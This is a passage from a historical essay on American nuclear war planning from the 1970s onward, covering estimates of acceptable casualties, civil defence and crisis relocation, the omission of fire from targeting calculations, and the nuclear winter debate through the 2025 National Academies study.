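The higher estimates did not reverse the policy. Nixon had signed his directive before Schlesinger gave the Senate any figures, and Schlesinger had approved detailed guidance for the war planners on 3 April 1974, five months before the 800,000 estimate. His figures helped him defend a decision the administration had already made. In June 1975 the White House prepared an answer for reporters who asked about training for limited nuclear war. It described flexibility in the use of nuclear weapons as "not new", according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Limited U.S. Strategic Nuclear Posture* (1975).

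SIOP-5, the plan based on Schlesinger's new guidance, took effect in early 1976. It added smaller attacks and kept the large ones. The guidance discussed limited options only in general terms, which Burr thinks may reflect the difficulty of inventing plausible ones. It was much more specific about the major attacks, which had to do moderate damage to about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese industry that supported war.

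Kissinger had told Nixon that the aim of a large attack was now to prevent the Soviet Union from soon becoming a major power again, rather than the "wholesale destruction of Soviet military forces, people, and industry." As Burr points out, Kissinger did not explain how the United States could destroy a country's economic and political structures without destroying its people.

The dispute also tied limited options more closely to civil defence, since shelter so strongly affected the number of deaths. The Pentagon began to justify city evacuation plans as a necessary part of the new strategy. Gerard Smith, who had questioned the destructiveness of the war plans in the 1950s and later negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, agreed that the strategy would need a major civil defence programme to be credible, and asked whether Americans would support one. The administration cut the civil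 defence agency's 1977 budget by nearly a quarter.

The Pentagon did not continue to discuss civilian deaths publicly. *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, a later Scientific American article by independent analysts, could find only one public discussion of the subject by the Department of Defense, in 1975. The vulnerability of American missiles became a political issue in the 1980 presidential campaign, but the number of civilians who would die in an attack on them did not come up.

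## Acceptable American losses in the war-fighting debate of the 1980s

In the summer of 1980, Colin Gray and Keith Payne, two analysts at Kahn's Hudson Institute, suggested that the United States could win a nuclear war with losses of about 20 million Americans. Less than two years later, the Joint Chiefs prepared a briefing for President Reagan in which a massive Soviet attack killed 80 million.

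### Gray and Payne's theory of victory

In *Victory is Possible*, Gray and Payne (1980) started from the same premise as Kahn's table, that nuclear wars could end in very different ways. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe, so a president might have to use them first. Gray and Payne argued that if Soviet retaliation would kill or injure at least 100 million Americans, the president should not attack and could not credibly threaten to. They concluded that deterrence required a war plan that a president could carry out.

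Gray had made part of this case a year earlier in *Nuclear strategy*, where he complained that if deterrence failed, a president would have to surrender or fight without a clear strategy. In a passage quoted by the Stimson Center, he and Payne now proposed that the United States aim to defeat the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery". Defeat meant destroying the Soviet state's ability to govern. American weapons would strike the Communist Party leadership, the KGB and the Moscow bureaucracy, and the Soviet Union might then break apart.

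To keep American losses down, the United States would first destroy as many Soviet weapons as it could before they were launched. Missile and air defences would stop some of the rest, and civil defence would protect people from whatever got through. Gray and Payne expected this combination to hold American casualties to roughly 20 million, and wrote in their article that a president should not attack if casualties would reach 100 million. They used the word "casualties", but readers have usually taken them to mean deaths. The Stimson Center, for example, gives their limit as 100 million deaths.

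They supplied no calculation for their estimate of 20 million. They acknowledged that the number would depend on American defences, the Soviet attack and the weather, but specified none of these. Drell had been able to criticise the Pentagon's 1974 estimate in detail because the Pentagon eventually explained its assumptions, but nobody could examine the 20 million in the same way.

Twenty million casualties was about 9 percent of the 1980 population, so the programme had to keep at least 91 percent of Americans alive. Kent's team had found that the Soviet Union could defeat such an effort for much less than it would cost the United States. By 1980 the Soviet Union had at least 6,000 strategic warheads. If American strikes and defences destroyed 95 percent of them, at least 300 would still arrive, and Kaysen had warned that even a few megatons on the largest cities could kill millions.

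American losses could have stayed near 20 million if the Soviet Union spared American cities. But Gray and Payne proposed to destroy the Soviet government, which would give its leaders little reason to spare them. If the cities were attacked, losses could stay that low only if most people left them beforehand.

### T. K. Jones and the buried machines

Thomas K. Jones, a manager at Boeing Aerospace, thought people and factories could survive nuclear war much better than most Americans supposed. He testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production on 17 November 1976, with Boeing's director of facilities and a specialist in nuclear effects. The hearing record, *Industrial Preparedness and Nuclear War Survival* (1976), includes Boeing's report on industrial survival and recovery.

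Boeing had studied whether a factory could protect its equipment from a nuclear attack by packing machines in shock-absorbing material and covering them with earth. The machines might then survive pressures that would flatten the building around them. In his testimony, Jones mainly warned about the Soviet Union. He argued that if it protected its machinery this way and evacuated its cities, it could recover within a few years, and the American threat to destroy it would lose much of its force.

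The tests covered only machines, and a factory also needs electricity, materials, transport and skilled workers. Kahn had run into the same difficulty when he tried to predict how quickly an economy would recover. Soviet planners also showed little sign of having organized their industry to survive a war. OTA pointed to the Kama River truck complex, which was the size of Manhattan and produced about a fifth of all Soviet motor vehicles. A CIA study that OTA summarized found that Soviet measures "could not prevent massive industrial damage". The study gave Jones more support on casualties. It estimated that a worst-case attack could kill or injure well over 100 million people, but that a week of preparation might reduce casualties to the low tens of millions.

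By late 1981 Jones was a deputy under secretary of defense responsible for strategic and theatre nuclear forces. He told *Los Angeles Times* reporter Robert Scheer that Americans could dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and pile three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said, in the version quoted in the Peace Calendar's review of Scheer's book, *With Enough Shovels* (1982).

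Digging a shelter was better advice against fallout than it sounded. Three feet of packed earth stops nearly all the radiation, so a family well away from the explosions would have a good chance of surviving if it had a day to dig and enough food and water. But "everybody" would include people in the target areas, people who could not dig, and people caught by an attack without warning. Survivors would also need food after leaving their shelters, which the advice did not address.

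### Crisis relocation

Under the government's crisis relocation programme, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) planned to evacuate about 400 likely target areas, home to roughly two-thirds of Americans, if war seemed close. People would drive to small towns and shelter in schools, churches and other buildings, with earth piled against the walls to keep out radiation. Essential workers would commute back to the cities.

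In 1982 Reagan asked for $4.2 billion over seven years for a civil defence programme centred on crisis relocation. The Center for Defense Information's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982), a critical account, estimated that the programme could eventually cost more than $10 billion. FEMA claimed that it would double the share of Americans who survived a major attack, from about 40 percent to about 80.

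Even if the plan worked as FEMA claimed, 20 percent of the population, or about 46 million people, would die, more than twice Gray and Payne's figure. To reach that figure, missile defence and strikes on Soviet weapons would have to save another 26 million people.

The 80 percent figure also depended on several days of warning and on the enemy not attacking before the evacuation was finished. The evacuation could make an attack more likely, since Soviet leaders might see it as preparation for an American first strike. And the Soviet Union could aim some of its weapons at the places where people had gone.

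Doctors objected that the survival rate left out deaths in the weeks after an attack. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981, Herbert Abrams and William Von Kaenel argued that infectious disease would spread among survivors weakened by radiation and crowded into shelters with poor sanitation and few medicines. *The Counterfeit Ark* (1984), a collection on crisis relocation edited by Jennifer Leaning and Langley Keyes, argued that the plan was unworkable and its promise of protection false. The doctors had no more experience of such an evacuation than FEMA did, but they considered the weeks that evacuees would spend in borrowed buildings with whatever supplies had reached them.

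Many towns and cities refused to take part in the planning, Congress provided much less money than Reagan wanted, and FEMA gave up crisis relocation as a separate programme in 1985.

### What Carter and Reagan ordered

The official directives on nuclear targeting were more cautious about victory than Gray and Payne were, and they set no acceptable number of American deaths. Carter signed the first, *Presidential Directive/NSC–59* (PD-59), on 25 July 1980, the same summer Gray and Payne's article appeared. The Office of the Historian has published its text.

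Carter directed planners to choose methods of attack that would limit damage to cities, general industry and population outside the listed target categories, but only as far as was "consistent with effectively covering the objective target". A command post in the middle of a city therefore remained a target. Where appropriate, planners were also to let the president withhold some attacks to reduce such damage. Unlike Gray and Payne's number, which concerned Americans, these rules concerned people in the countries under attack.

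PD-59 required the ability to fight "successfully", but its stated purpose was to convince an adversary that no plausible outcome would be a victory. In *Nuclear Employment Policy*, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980), gave him a further reason to sign the directive, which was that it would help persuade the Soviet Union and American allies that the United States would not be "paralyzed in a crisis between cataclysmic options and capitulation". Gray had described the president's dilemma in nearly the same way.

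Reagan replaced PD-59 in October 1981 with National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13). The White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, which contains the full text, states that the United States and its allies "must prevail" if a nuclear attack occurs. The instruction to limit collateral damage was almost the same as Carter's but no longer mentioned population. Reagan also endorsed defences that would limit damage and improve the prospects for recovery, and left the details to other documents.

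NSDD-13 was closer to Gray and Payne's position than PD-59 had been, since it combined the aim of prevailing in war with defences at home and attacks on Soviet leaders. It still set no limit on deaths. Carter and Reagan both wanted to hold back attacks on general industry at first. Reagan's stated reason was to leave Soviet leaders with something to lose, so that they would end the war before attacking American cities.

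The officials behind PD-59 disagreed about what a nuclear war would be like and about how to deter one. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, imagined days and weeks of searching for worthwhile military targets, with no mass killing of civilians. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed at a 1979 meeting that the threat to their population was what really deterred Soviet leaders, but Brown thought otherwise.

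The instructions to spare civilians had little effect on the war plan for several years. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* cites Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, who said the planning staff had defined a city in such a way that the attack would have obliterated cities even if the president had chosen the option to withhold attacks on them. Miller also said that Soviet leaders could not have distinguished one of the supposedly limited attacks from a major one. Truly limited options became available only in the late 1980s.

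### Could a president carry it out?

Michael Howard, a British military historian, answered Gray in *On Fighting a Nuclear War* (1981) by asking what political purpose such a war could serve. After tens of millions of deaths, he argued, the differences between the American and Soviet systems would seem small compared with the difference between life before and after the war. An American government trying to keep order among the survivors would probably have to become authoritarian. Howard's objection would hold even if Gray and Payne were right about the 20 million.

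Howard was not opposed to civil defence. In January 1980 he wrote to *The Times* of London urging the British government to consider it together with cruise missiles and the country's own deterrent. The historian E. P. Thompson reprinted and attacked the letter in his anti-nuclear pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*. Howard accepted that protecting people could support deterrence, but not that it made victory a sensible aim.

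Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky attacked the programme's feasibility in *MAD Versus NUTS* (1981). They argued that each superpower held the other's population hostage, a physical fact that changing the targets would not alter, because both sides had thousands of weapons, a few of which could destroy a city, and no defence could be nearly perfect. In *Victory Is Not Possible*, Beres (1983) added that plans for fighting a nuclear war were unlikely to deter the Soviet Union any better than the existing strategy.

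PD-59's emphasis on Soviet leaders could make a nuclear war harder to stop. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to "turn off the war" if the United States destroyed Soviet command centres. A war that ended early might kill far fewer than 80 million Americans, but someone in Moscow had to be able to stop it. The problem was worse in Gray and Payne's plan because they wanted to destroy the political leadership, whereas Carter had provided for withholding attacks on it.

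Gray and Payne replied that critics of war planning still relied on a nuclear threat but had no plan that a president could reasonably carry out if the threat failed. This was a serious criticism of American policy in Europe, which depended on a willingness to use nuclear weapons first.

However, needing a survivable war plan does not show that one exists. The United States could also have reduced its dependence on first use by strengthening its conventional forces. And a threat can deter even if the other side thinks it will probably not be carried out, as long as the possible loss is large enough. Gray and Payne's argument therefore depended heavily on a casualty estimate they had not calculated. If the estimate was wrong, a president who trusted it might start a war expecting 20 million casualties and lose several times as many people.

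### What Reagan heard

Reagan received his first full briefing on the war plan on 26 February 1982, four months after his administration issued NSDD-13. His aides arranged it because he was about to observe a large nuclear exercise and they did not think he knew enough about the plan. According to the outline prepared for the briefing, a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans "without civil defense".

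The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* contains an earlier official range, for 1978. The table lists these estimates alongside the claims made for civil defence and war-fighting.

| Source | Conditions | American losses |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Payne, 1980 | Strikes on Soviet weapons, missile and air defence, civil defence | About 20 million casualties |
| FEMA's claim for crisis relocation | Cities evacuated before the attack | About 46 million deaths |
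| Briefing outline for Reagan, 1982 | No civil defence | 80 million deaths |
| CIA summary, 1978 | People remain in place | 72 to 137 million deaths |

The FEMA figure applies its 80 percent survival rate to a population of about 230 million. The figures are based on different attacks, so the differences between the rows do not measure how many lives each programme would have saved. The estimated benefit of evacuation also depended heavily on the starting point. FEMA's claim that only 40 percent would survive without relocation implied about 138 million deaths, so evacuation appeared to save 92 million people. If the starting point were instead the 80 million deaths in Reagan's briefing, the same survival rate would mean 34 million lives saved.

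The National Security Archive notes that the briefing figure may also have been too low because planners usually emphasized blast. Scientists had not yet published their first calculations of nuclear winter.

Nobody knows what Reagan thought of the briefing. Thomas Reed, the aide who organized it, later wrote that Reagan's questions showed he was trying to understand the "incredible consequences" of a nuclear exchange. A few days later, in the White House Situation Room, Reagan watched a preview of the exercise in which much of the United States turned red on a map. In the scenario, the Soviet Union attacked with 5,000 megatons and killed the president, played by former secretary of state William Rogers. Reagan's diary for that day mentions only that he was working on speeches.

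In March 1982, soon after the briefing, Reagan told reporters that everybody would lose a nuclear war, and in April he said that such a war could not be won and must never be fought. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* places these statements in the argument over whether victory was possible. They directly contradicted Gray and Payne and were hard to reconcile with the phrase "must prevail" in his own directive. The briefing may not explain the statements, despite the timing, because Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years, and his advisers had wondered before he took office whether he would retaliate at all.

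The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* gives a different account, in which Reagan first heard the war plan in late 1983 and learned that a winnable war would kill at least 60 million people. The declassified records contradict that date, but Reagan did have another briefing in November 1983, which he described in his diary as "most sobering". In his 1990 memoir, he remembered the Pentagon's estimate as at least 150 million American deaths even if the United States won, and wrote that he had thought the officials who believed a nuclear war was winnable were "crazy".

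Reagan disliked the figures but still prepared for a war. In September 1982 he approved secret arrangements to disperse possible successors so that a government would survive an attack on Washington. Six months later he announced a research programme on missile defence, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Gray and Payne, by contrast, had wanted missile defence so that a president could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons.

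## Fire and nuclear winter left out of the war plans

The estimate of 80 million American deaths in Reagan's 1982 briefing probably left out most of the effects of burning cities. American war planners did not count the fires, which could kill people well beyond the area that blast destroyed, or their smoke, which could cool the climate enough to ruin harvests in countries far from the war.

Officials might leave an effect out because they cannot calculate it, because they do not need it to destroy the target, or because they do not want to know how much damage it would do. An engineer could defend the first two reasons. The third would mean that someone kept inconvenient results out of the figures.

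### What fire adds to the death toll

A mass fire, or firestorm, begins when a fireball ignites thousands of small fires at almost the same moment. Hot air rises from them and cooler air rushes in along the ground to replace it. This wind fans the flames, which heat more air and strengthen the wind. The physicist Theodore Postol, in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986), cites calculations in which the average air temperature inside such a fire exceeds the boiling point of water, even in a lightly built city. People in basements could die from carbon monoxide or from the heat of the rubble above them.

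Government agencies estimated deaths by assuming that each level of overpressure would kill the same share of people as it had at Hiroshima. About 30 percent of the people 1.5 kilometres from the centre died there, where the pressure was about 5 psi. A one-megaton air burst produces 5 psi at 6.5 kilometres, so analysts assumed that 30 percent of the people at that distance would die.

This method understates the reach of fire because heat and blast grow at different rates as weapons get bigger. If W is the yield, the distance R at which each effect reaches a given strength follows

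R(blast) ∝ W^(1/3) and R(heat) ∝ W^(1/2).

A megaton is 80 times the 12.5 kilotons that Postol used for Hiroshima, so a given blast pressure reaches 4.3 times as far, and heat would reach almost 9 times as far if the air absorbed none of it. With good visibility, a one-megaton burst delivers about 10 calories per square centimetre at 12 kilometres, where the pressure is only 2 psi. People at Hiroshima's 5-psi ring received only slightly more heat. The Hiroshima death rates include deaths from fire, but analysts who scale them by pressure alone greatly underestimate how far from the centre the fires would reach.

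As a crude alternative, Postol suggested counting everyone within 12 kilometres as dead. The table applies both methods to the first section's uniform city of 10,000 people per square kilometre, but with the bomb exploding in the air. The blast row counts everyone inside the 5-psi ring as dead. The other rows show how the result changes if weather, snow or cloud halves or doubles the burning area.

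| Method | Radius (km) | Area (sq km) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast, 5 psi | 6.5 | 133 | 1.3 million |
| Fire, half the baseline area | 8.5 | 226 | 2.3 million |
| Fire, baseline | 12 | 452 | 4.5 million |
| Fire, twice the baseline area | 17 | 908 | 9.1 million |

Real cities are less densely populated towards the edges, so the wider circles would contain fewer people than this. Postol estimated that the standard method could understate deaths by a factor of two to four for attacks in or near American cities. It would also overstate the number of injured people needing treatment, because many of them would die in the fires.

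He compared an attack on the centres of the 100 largest cities with a much smaller attack on industry that was not meant to kill large numbers of people. He found that, with fire included, the industrial attack might kill two to three times as many people as the government method predicted for the attack on city centres. If that is right, targeting factories instead of populations would spare far fewer lives than officials supposed.

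The size of the fire is the weakest part of the calculation, and Postol called the 12-kilometre circle highly speculative. Some people inside the circle might also survive. The Tokyo raid of March 1945 burned nearly four times the area that burned at Hiroshima but killed about as many people, probably because the fire spread more slowly and many could still escape through the streets. Hiroshima is the better guide because a nuclear explosion would block the streets and start fires at the same time. Even if the fire burned only half the baseline area, it would kill about 70 percent more people in the uniform city than the blast method predicts.

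### Why planners counted only blast

Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, wrote the best-known account of this omission. In *City on Fire*, Eden (2004) argued that ignoring fire allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. Because planners underestimated the destruction each weapon would cause, they asked for too many weapons and underestimated how many people those weapons would kill.

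In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden explains the omission by the way organizations define their problems. The Air Force believed in precision bombing, so its analysts wanted to know what it took to knock down a particular building. By the early 1950s, according to Burr's *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004), they had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy, but they had nothing comparable for fire.

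The methods of collecting evidence widened the gap between what was known about blast and what was known about fire. In Nevada, testers built houses to measure the effects of blast. To keep them from burning, they painted the walls white, hung reflective metal blinds in the windows and left out gas and electricity. The physicist Harold Brode, who spent decades studying blast for the government, recalls in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that some of the official surveyors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed because fire damage made the blast damage harder to assess. He adds that civil engineers helped design the early targeting methods, but no fire experts of similar standing did.

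The planners knew about mass fires. In a 1952 study, RAND warned that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the centre. In November 1960 Thomas Gates, then secretary of defense, told the head of Strategic Air Command that counting only blast damage had perhaps raised weapon requirements "unrealistically". Kistiakowsky made the same criticism to Eisenhower, and Burke told his admirals that many firestorms were certain.

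The planning staff answered in a June 1961 study, which Burr reproduces with heavy deletions. They concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur" and cited Nagasaki as a case where none had. Eden, following Postol, argues that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, which spread up a sloping valley as if up a chimney. Even if the planners were right about Nagasaki, many SIOP-62 weapons were far larger than the bomb used there, and so better at starting fires.

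### Could they have calculated it?

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who reviewed Eden's book in 2005, objected that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He thought overworked officials had used the methods they had, and that Eden was wrong to see a conspiracy. He also thought she had exaggerated the importance of fire by choosing a ground-level explosion, which reduces the area of blast damage.

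Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that her example was a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, and that she had argued "vigorously" against explaining the omission by organizational interests. She was right on both points, though the objection about height still partly holds. Brode, who defended her, conceded that a higher burst might damage more of the city. But Postol's comparison used a burst more than 2 kilometres up, a height well suited to blast damage, and fire still reached much farther than blast.

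Zimmerman was also right that the fire calculations came late, but this was partly because planners had chosen to concentrate on blast. The government had spent three decades paying people to study blast, and Brode thought that the same effort on fire might have changed how planners first chose targets for atomic bombs. He had a stake in the question, since Eden relied heavily on his work, but he was also one of the few people who had studied both effects for the government.

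### How fire nearly entered the plan

In June 1983 Brode and his colleague Richard Small reported to the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that studied weapon effects, that predictions of fire damage could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions". They argued that a nuclear explosion over a city would start so many fires at once that uncertainties about weather and construction mattered less than planners believed. During the 1980s they developed a method that could have added fire to the vulnerability numbers. A 1990 study for the agency estimated that the radius of fire damage was 2 to 5 times that of blast damage, or 4 to 25 times the area.

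Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, ended the research in the early 1990s. He still thought fire was unpredictable, but he gave Eden another reason for ending the work, which Burr quotes: "to my mind, fire is gravy." In Colley's view, fire made everything worse but did not need to be measured.

Leaving fire out makes sense for a planner who must guarantee that a building is destroyed, because if blast will destroy it, fire adds nothing to the guarantee. It makes much less sense for an official deciding how many weapons to buy, since fire might let one weapon destroy what would take several by blast alone. The planner's need for a guarantee doesn't justify leaving fire out of an estimate of civilian deaths.

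Some official work continued. The Nautilus Institute's list of Eden's papers includes a guide to nuclear fire that Brode wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000 and material for a workshop the agency held in 2004.

### From a burning city to a failed harvest

Smoke from the same fires could affect people far from any explosion. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, divides this process into steps that researchers calculate separately.

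Researchers start the calculation by specifying how many weapons explode in a war, how large they are and where they fall. They then estimate how much material burns. Some survey the buildings and fuels in particular cities, while others assume a fixed amount of fuel for each resident. Several studies have assumed that every bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima.

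The amount of soot, the black carbon in smoke that absorbs sunlight, depends on what burns and how intensely. More intense fires tend to produce less smoke, but a larger share of it is soot.

How long the soot stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. Rain washes most of it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can remain there for years. Sunlight also warms the soot and the air around it, which can lift the soot higher still.

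Winds spread the soot around the hemisphere and perhaps the globe. Less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools quickly and rainfall declines. Crops fail if the growing season becomes too short, too dark or too dry, and a brief freeze at the wrong time could destroy a year's harvest.

### Two calculations in 1983

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much smoke a nuclear war could produce. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated the smoke's effect on temperature in a paper published in *Science* in December 1983, which became known as TTAPS after their surname initials. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons cooled the land to about −20°C after a month and kept temperatures below normal for 300 days.

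The TTAPS model was very simple. It treated the whole hemisphere as a single column of air over land and spread the smoke evenly through it from the start. The oceans hold so much heat that they would have moderated the cooling, as the five scientists acknowledged.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had completed an internal study that August. According to the National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), the Livermore scientists assumed that about 6,300 warheads totaling 5,300 megatons would burn 13 billion tonnes of fuel in cities and forests. They found that smoke could block at least 90 percent of the sunlight reaching the Northern Hemisphere's surface. Average land temperatures there would fall by 5 to 10°C, and by up to 30°C in the middle of continents.

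The laboratory's scientists were frank about the weaknesses of their work. For example, they had assumed that the atmosphere would clean itself at the normal rate, and wrote that this was "clearly not valid" for an atmosphere full of smoke. But they judged that their results broadly agreed with TTAPS, which had been circulating privately for months.

The study is valuable evidence because the laboratory had no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger. Its founder, Edward Teller, was then promoting missile defence and looking for ways to refute TTAPS, but even he conceded in print that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter.

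### The Pentagon reports to Congress

Congress ordered Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger to report by March 1985 on the new science of nuclear winter and its implications for targeting, arms control and civil defence. Weinberger accepted the basic mechanism, but told Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985) that nobody could yet predict the size of the effect, "even in gross terms".

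He had good scientific grounds for caution. Besides the flaws in the TTAPS model, he cited a Pentagon-sponsored study of fires at 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. It found over 30 times less smoke in July, and almost 300 times less in January, than TTAPS had assumed for comparable fires. This was a serious criticism of TTAPS's assumptions about forest and grass fires, but it did not apply to burning cities. Early results from three-dimensional models suggested that rain might remove much of the smoke at low altitude, but that sunlight might lift the rest and keep it in the air for longer.

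The National Academy of Sciences had published its own review three months earlier, with the Pentagon's support. It found the same uncertainties but also a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone. Weinberger quoted this finding and called the review especially useful.

Weinberger then concluded that existing policy was sound. He argued that the United States did not target populations and that its newer, more accurate weapons had smaller yields. The total yield of the stockpile had fallen by nearly three quarters in about 20 years. The president's limited options might one day let planners avoid the targets that produced the most smoke. Exploding weapons closer to the ground might also start fewer fires, but it would cause more fallout. He said the Pentagon knew too little to judge such measures, so he proposed no immediate change to the war plan.

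Not targeting populations does little to limit smoke, because an attack on a factory or ministry in a city would also burn the city around it. According to Frank Miller, the war plan of those years did not really spare cities.

Weinberger was also inconsistent about scientific uncertainty. He considered the science too immature to justify changing targeting or civil defence, yet he wrote that possible climatic effects added "urgency" to the administration's programme of new weapons, and he presented missile defence as a potential answer to nuclear winter.

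### A warning about evacuation

A few months later the Defense Nuclear Agency received a more worrying assessment from Palomar Corporation, a private consulting firm. The Los Angeles Times obtained the 73-page document under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on it in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Palomar stated that American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust an attack on a given target would produce.

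Palomar warned that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival". The government expected to look after evacuees for days or a few weeks, but in a nuclear winter they would need food, fuel, water and shelter from the cold for months. FEMA's promise of 80 percent survival therefore depended on supplies that nobody had stored. A FEMA spokesman acknowledged that the agency had not examined the long-term implications.

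The consultants also thought that nuclear winter could make limited options less credible. An American attack big enough to cause one could threaten the survival of the United States even if no weapon exploded on its territory, so Soviet leaders might not believe that a president would order it. Sagan had made a similar argument about a successful first strike. The consultants also warned that leaders who feared the smoke from a large attack on missile silos might prefer a small one on the enemy's command centres, which would need far fewer warheads.

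The Pentagon said that the report did not represent official policy and that it would consider it along with other research.

### How high the soot rises

Interest in nuclear winter faded with the end of the Cold War. Research revived in 2007, when several of the original scientists and younger colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that even this much smaller war could cool the land by 1 to 2°C for years and reduce rainfall by about 10 percent. A 2008 study simulated a large war with modern models and found cooling of 7 to 8°C that lasted for years and was still 4°C after a decade.

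The main scientific dispute since then has been about the fires. Michael Mills and colleagues had simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found global cooling of 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C after about five years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, simulated the same war with the same climate model, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

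Scouras and colleagues trace the difference to how high the smoke rose. The Los Alamos team simulated the fire itself and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove. Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the team had modelled the wrong kind of fire. In their view, a dense Indian or Pakistani city would contain more fuel and could develop a firestorm, which would carry soot much higher.

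A team at Livermore then simulated the fires as well. In its simulations, the smoke rose higher than in earlier studies, so the cooling was greater than Los Alamos had found but shorter than Mills's group had calculated. This suggests that both earlier results were sensitive to their assumptions, but it does not show which kind of fire a real attack would cause.

The dispute matters greatly for the largest casualty estimate in this literature. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues projected that famine could kill more than 5 billion people after a war between the United States and Russia. That is about eight times the worldwide total that Ellsberg remembered from 1961, and most of the deaths would be in countries that took no part in the war. The researchers assumed that 150 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, without simulating the burning cities, then used climate and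 crop models to estimate how much food would remain.

The estimate of 5 billion deaths therefore depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and it could be much too large if far less gets there than assumed. With the assumed amount, a catastrophic loss of food would be very likely, but the number of deaths would still depend on how people shared and traded the remaining food and replaced what was lost. The Los Alamos result does not refute this estimate, because the team studied a much smaller war in different cities.

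### Official interest since the Cold War

Scouras and colleagues found that government interest in nuclear winter had remained low despite the new research. They mainly blamed the end of the Cold War, but also cited the mixing of science with politics, persistent uncertainties and a lack of practical remedies. A government that decided nuclear winter was real might have to change its arsenal or its whole policy of deterrence, which is much harder than funding another study. They looked only at public documents, so they may have missed classified work. They recommended that officials consider nuclear winter again when making policy and pay for sustained research.

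Congress had already asked for a new assessment in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The resulting study, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), sets out four scenarios for future research, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The committee assumed a country would use about half its weapons and keep the rest. But it ran no models of its own and did not connect the scenarios to particular outcomes, so it gave no estimate of cooling or deaths. Its instructions also excluded fallout.

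The committee identified the sources of uncertainty more precisely than earlier reviews had. It found that scientists understand the climate's response to soot fairly well but know much less about what modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how much soot urban fires emit and how high it rises. They also know little about how societies and food markets would react. These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next, so the National Academies recommended that several research groups run their models on the same inputs to find out why their results differ.

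Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, sees the disagreement as institutional. University and civilian scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories question it, and he suggests that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that severe cooling would undermine. The pattern is real, but Livermore's scientists broadly supported TTAPS in 1983, and their successors found more cooling than Los Alamos did. Ross's stronger point is that the laboratories have far more resources than the universities but do not work with them on shared assumptions. He reports that the Pentagon's own assessments have covered only prompt effects such as blast and local fallout. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

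### Incalculable, unnecessary or unwelcome

Some evidence suggests that officials suppressed results they disliked. In February 1957 John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" a Pentagon study and destroyed every copy. The study had concluded that smaller weapons could achieve the required destruction if planners counted the "bonus" effects of nuclear explosions that they overlooked. The National Security Archive notes that two of the TTAPS scientists, who worked for NASA, faced pressure from the agency not to present their findings on nuclear winter.

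Morse's letter is the best evidence that self-interest played a part, since smaller weapons would have weakened the Air Force's case for large ones. But the letter mentions fallout rather than fire, and nobody can now check what the study contained. People with no stake in the Air Force's budget also left fire out. In March 1957 Gerard Smith, who would soon question the destructiveness of the war plans, told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that an American attack could cause tens of millions of Soviet casualties. Burr points out that Smith described the destruction in terms of blast and did not count mass fires, which would have raised the total. Smith wanted Dulles to grasp the horror of such a war, so he had no reason to understate the destruction. His briefing supports Eden's view that counting blast had become a habit.

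The evidence on fire best supports a mixture of the two more innocent reasons. Planners at first could not calculate fire damage because they had put their effort into blast. When Brode offered a method, Colley doubted it and thought planners did not need it anyway.

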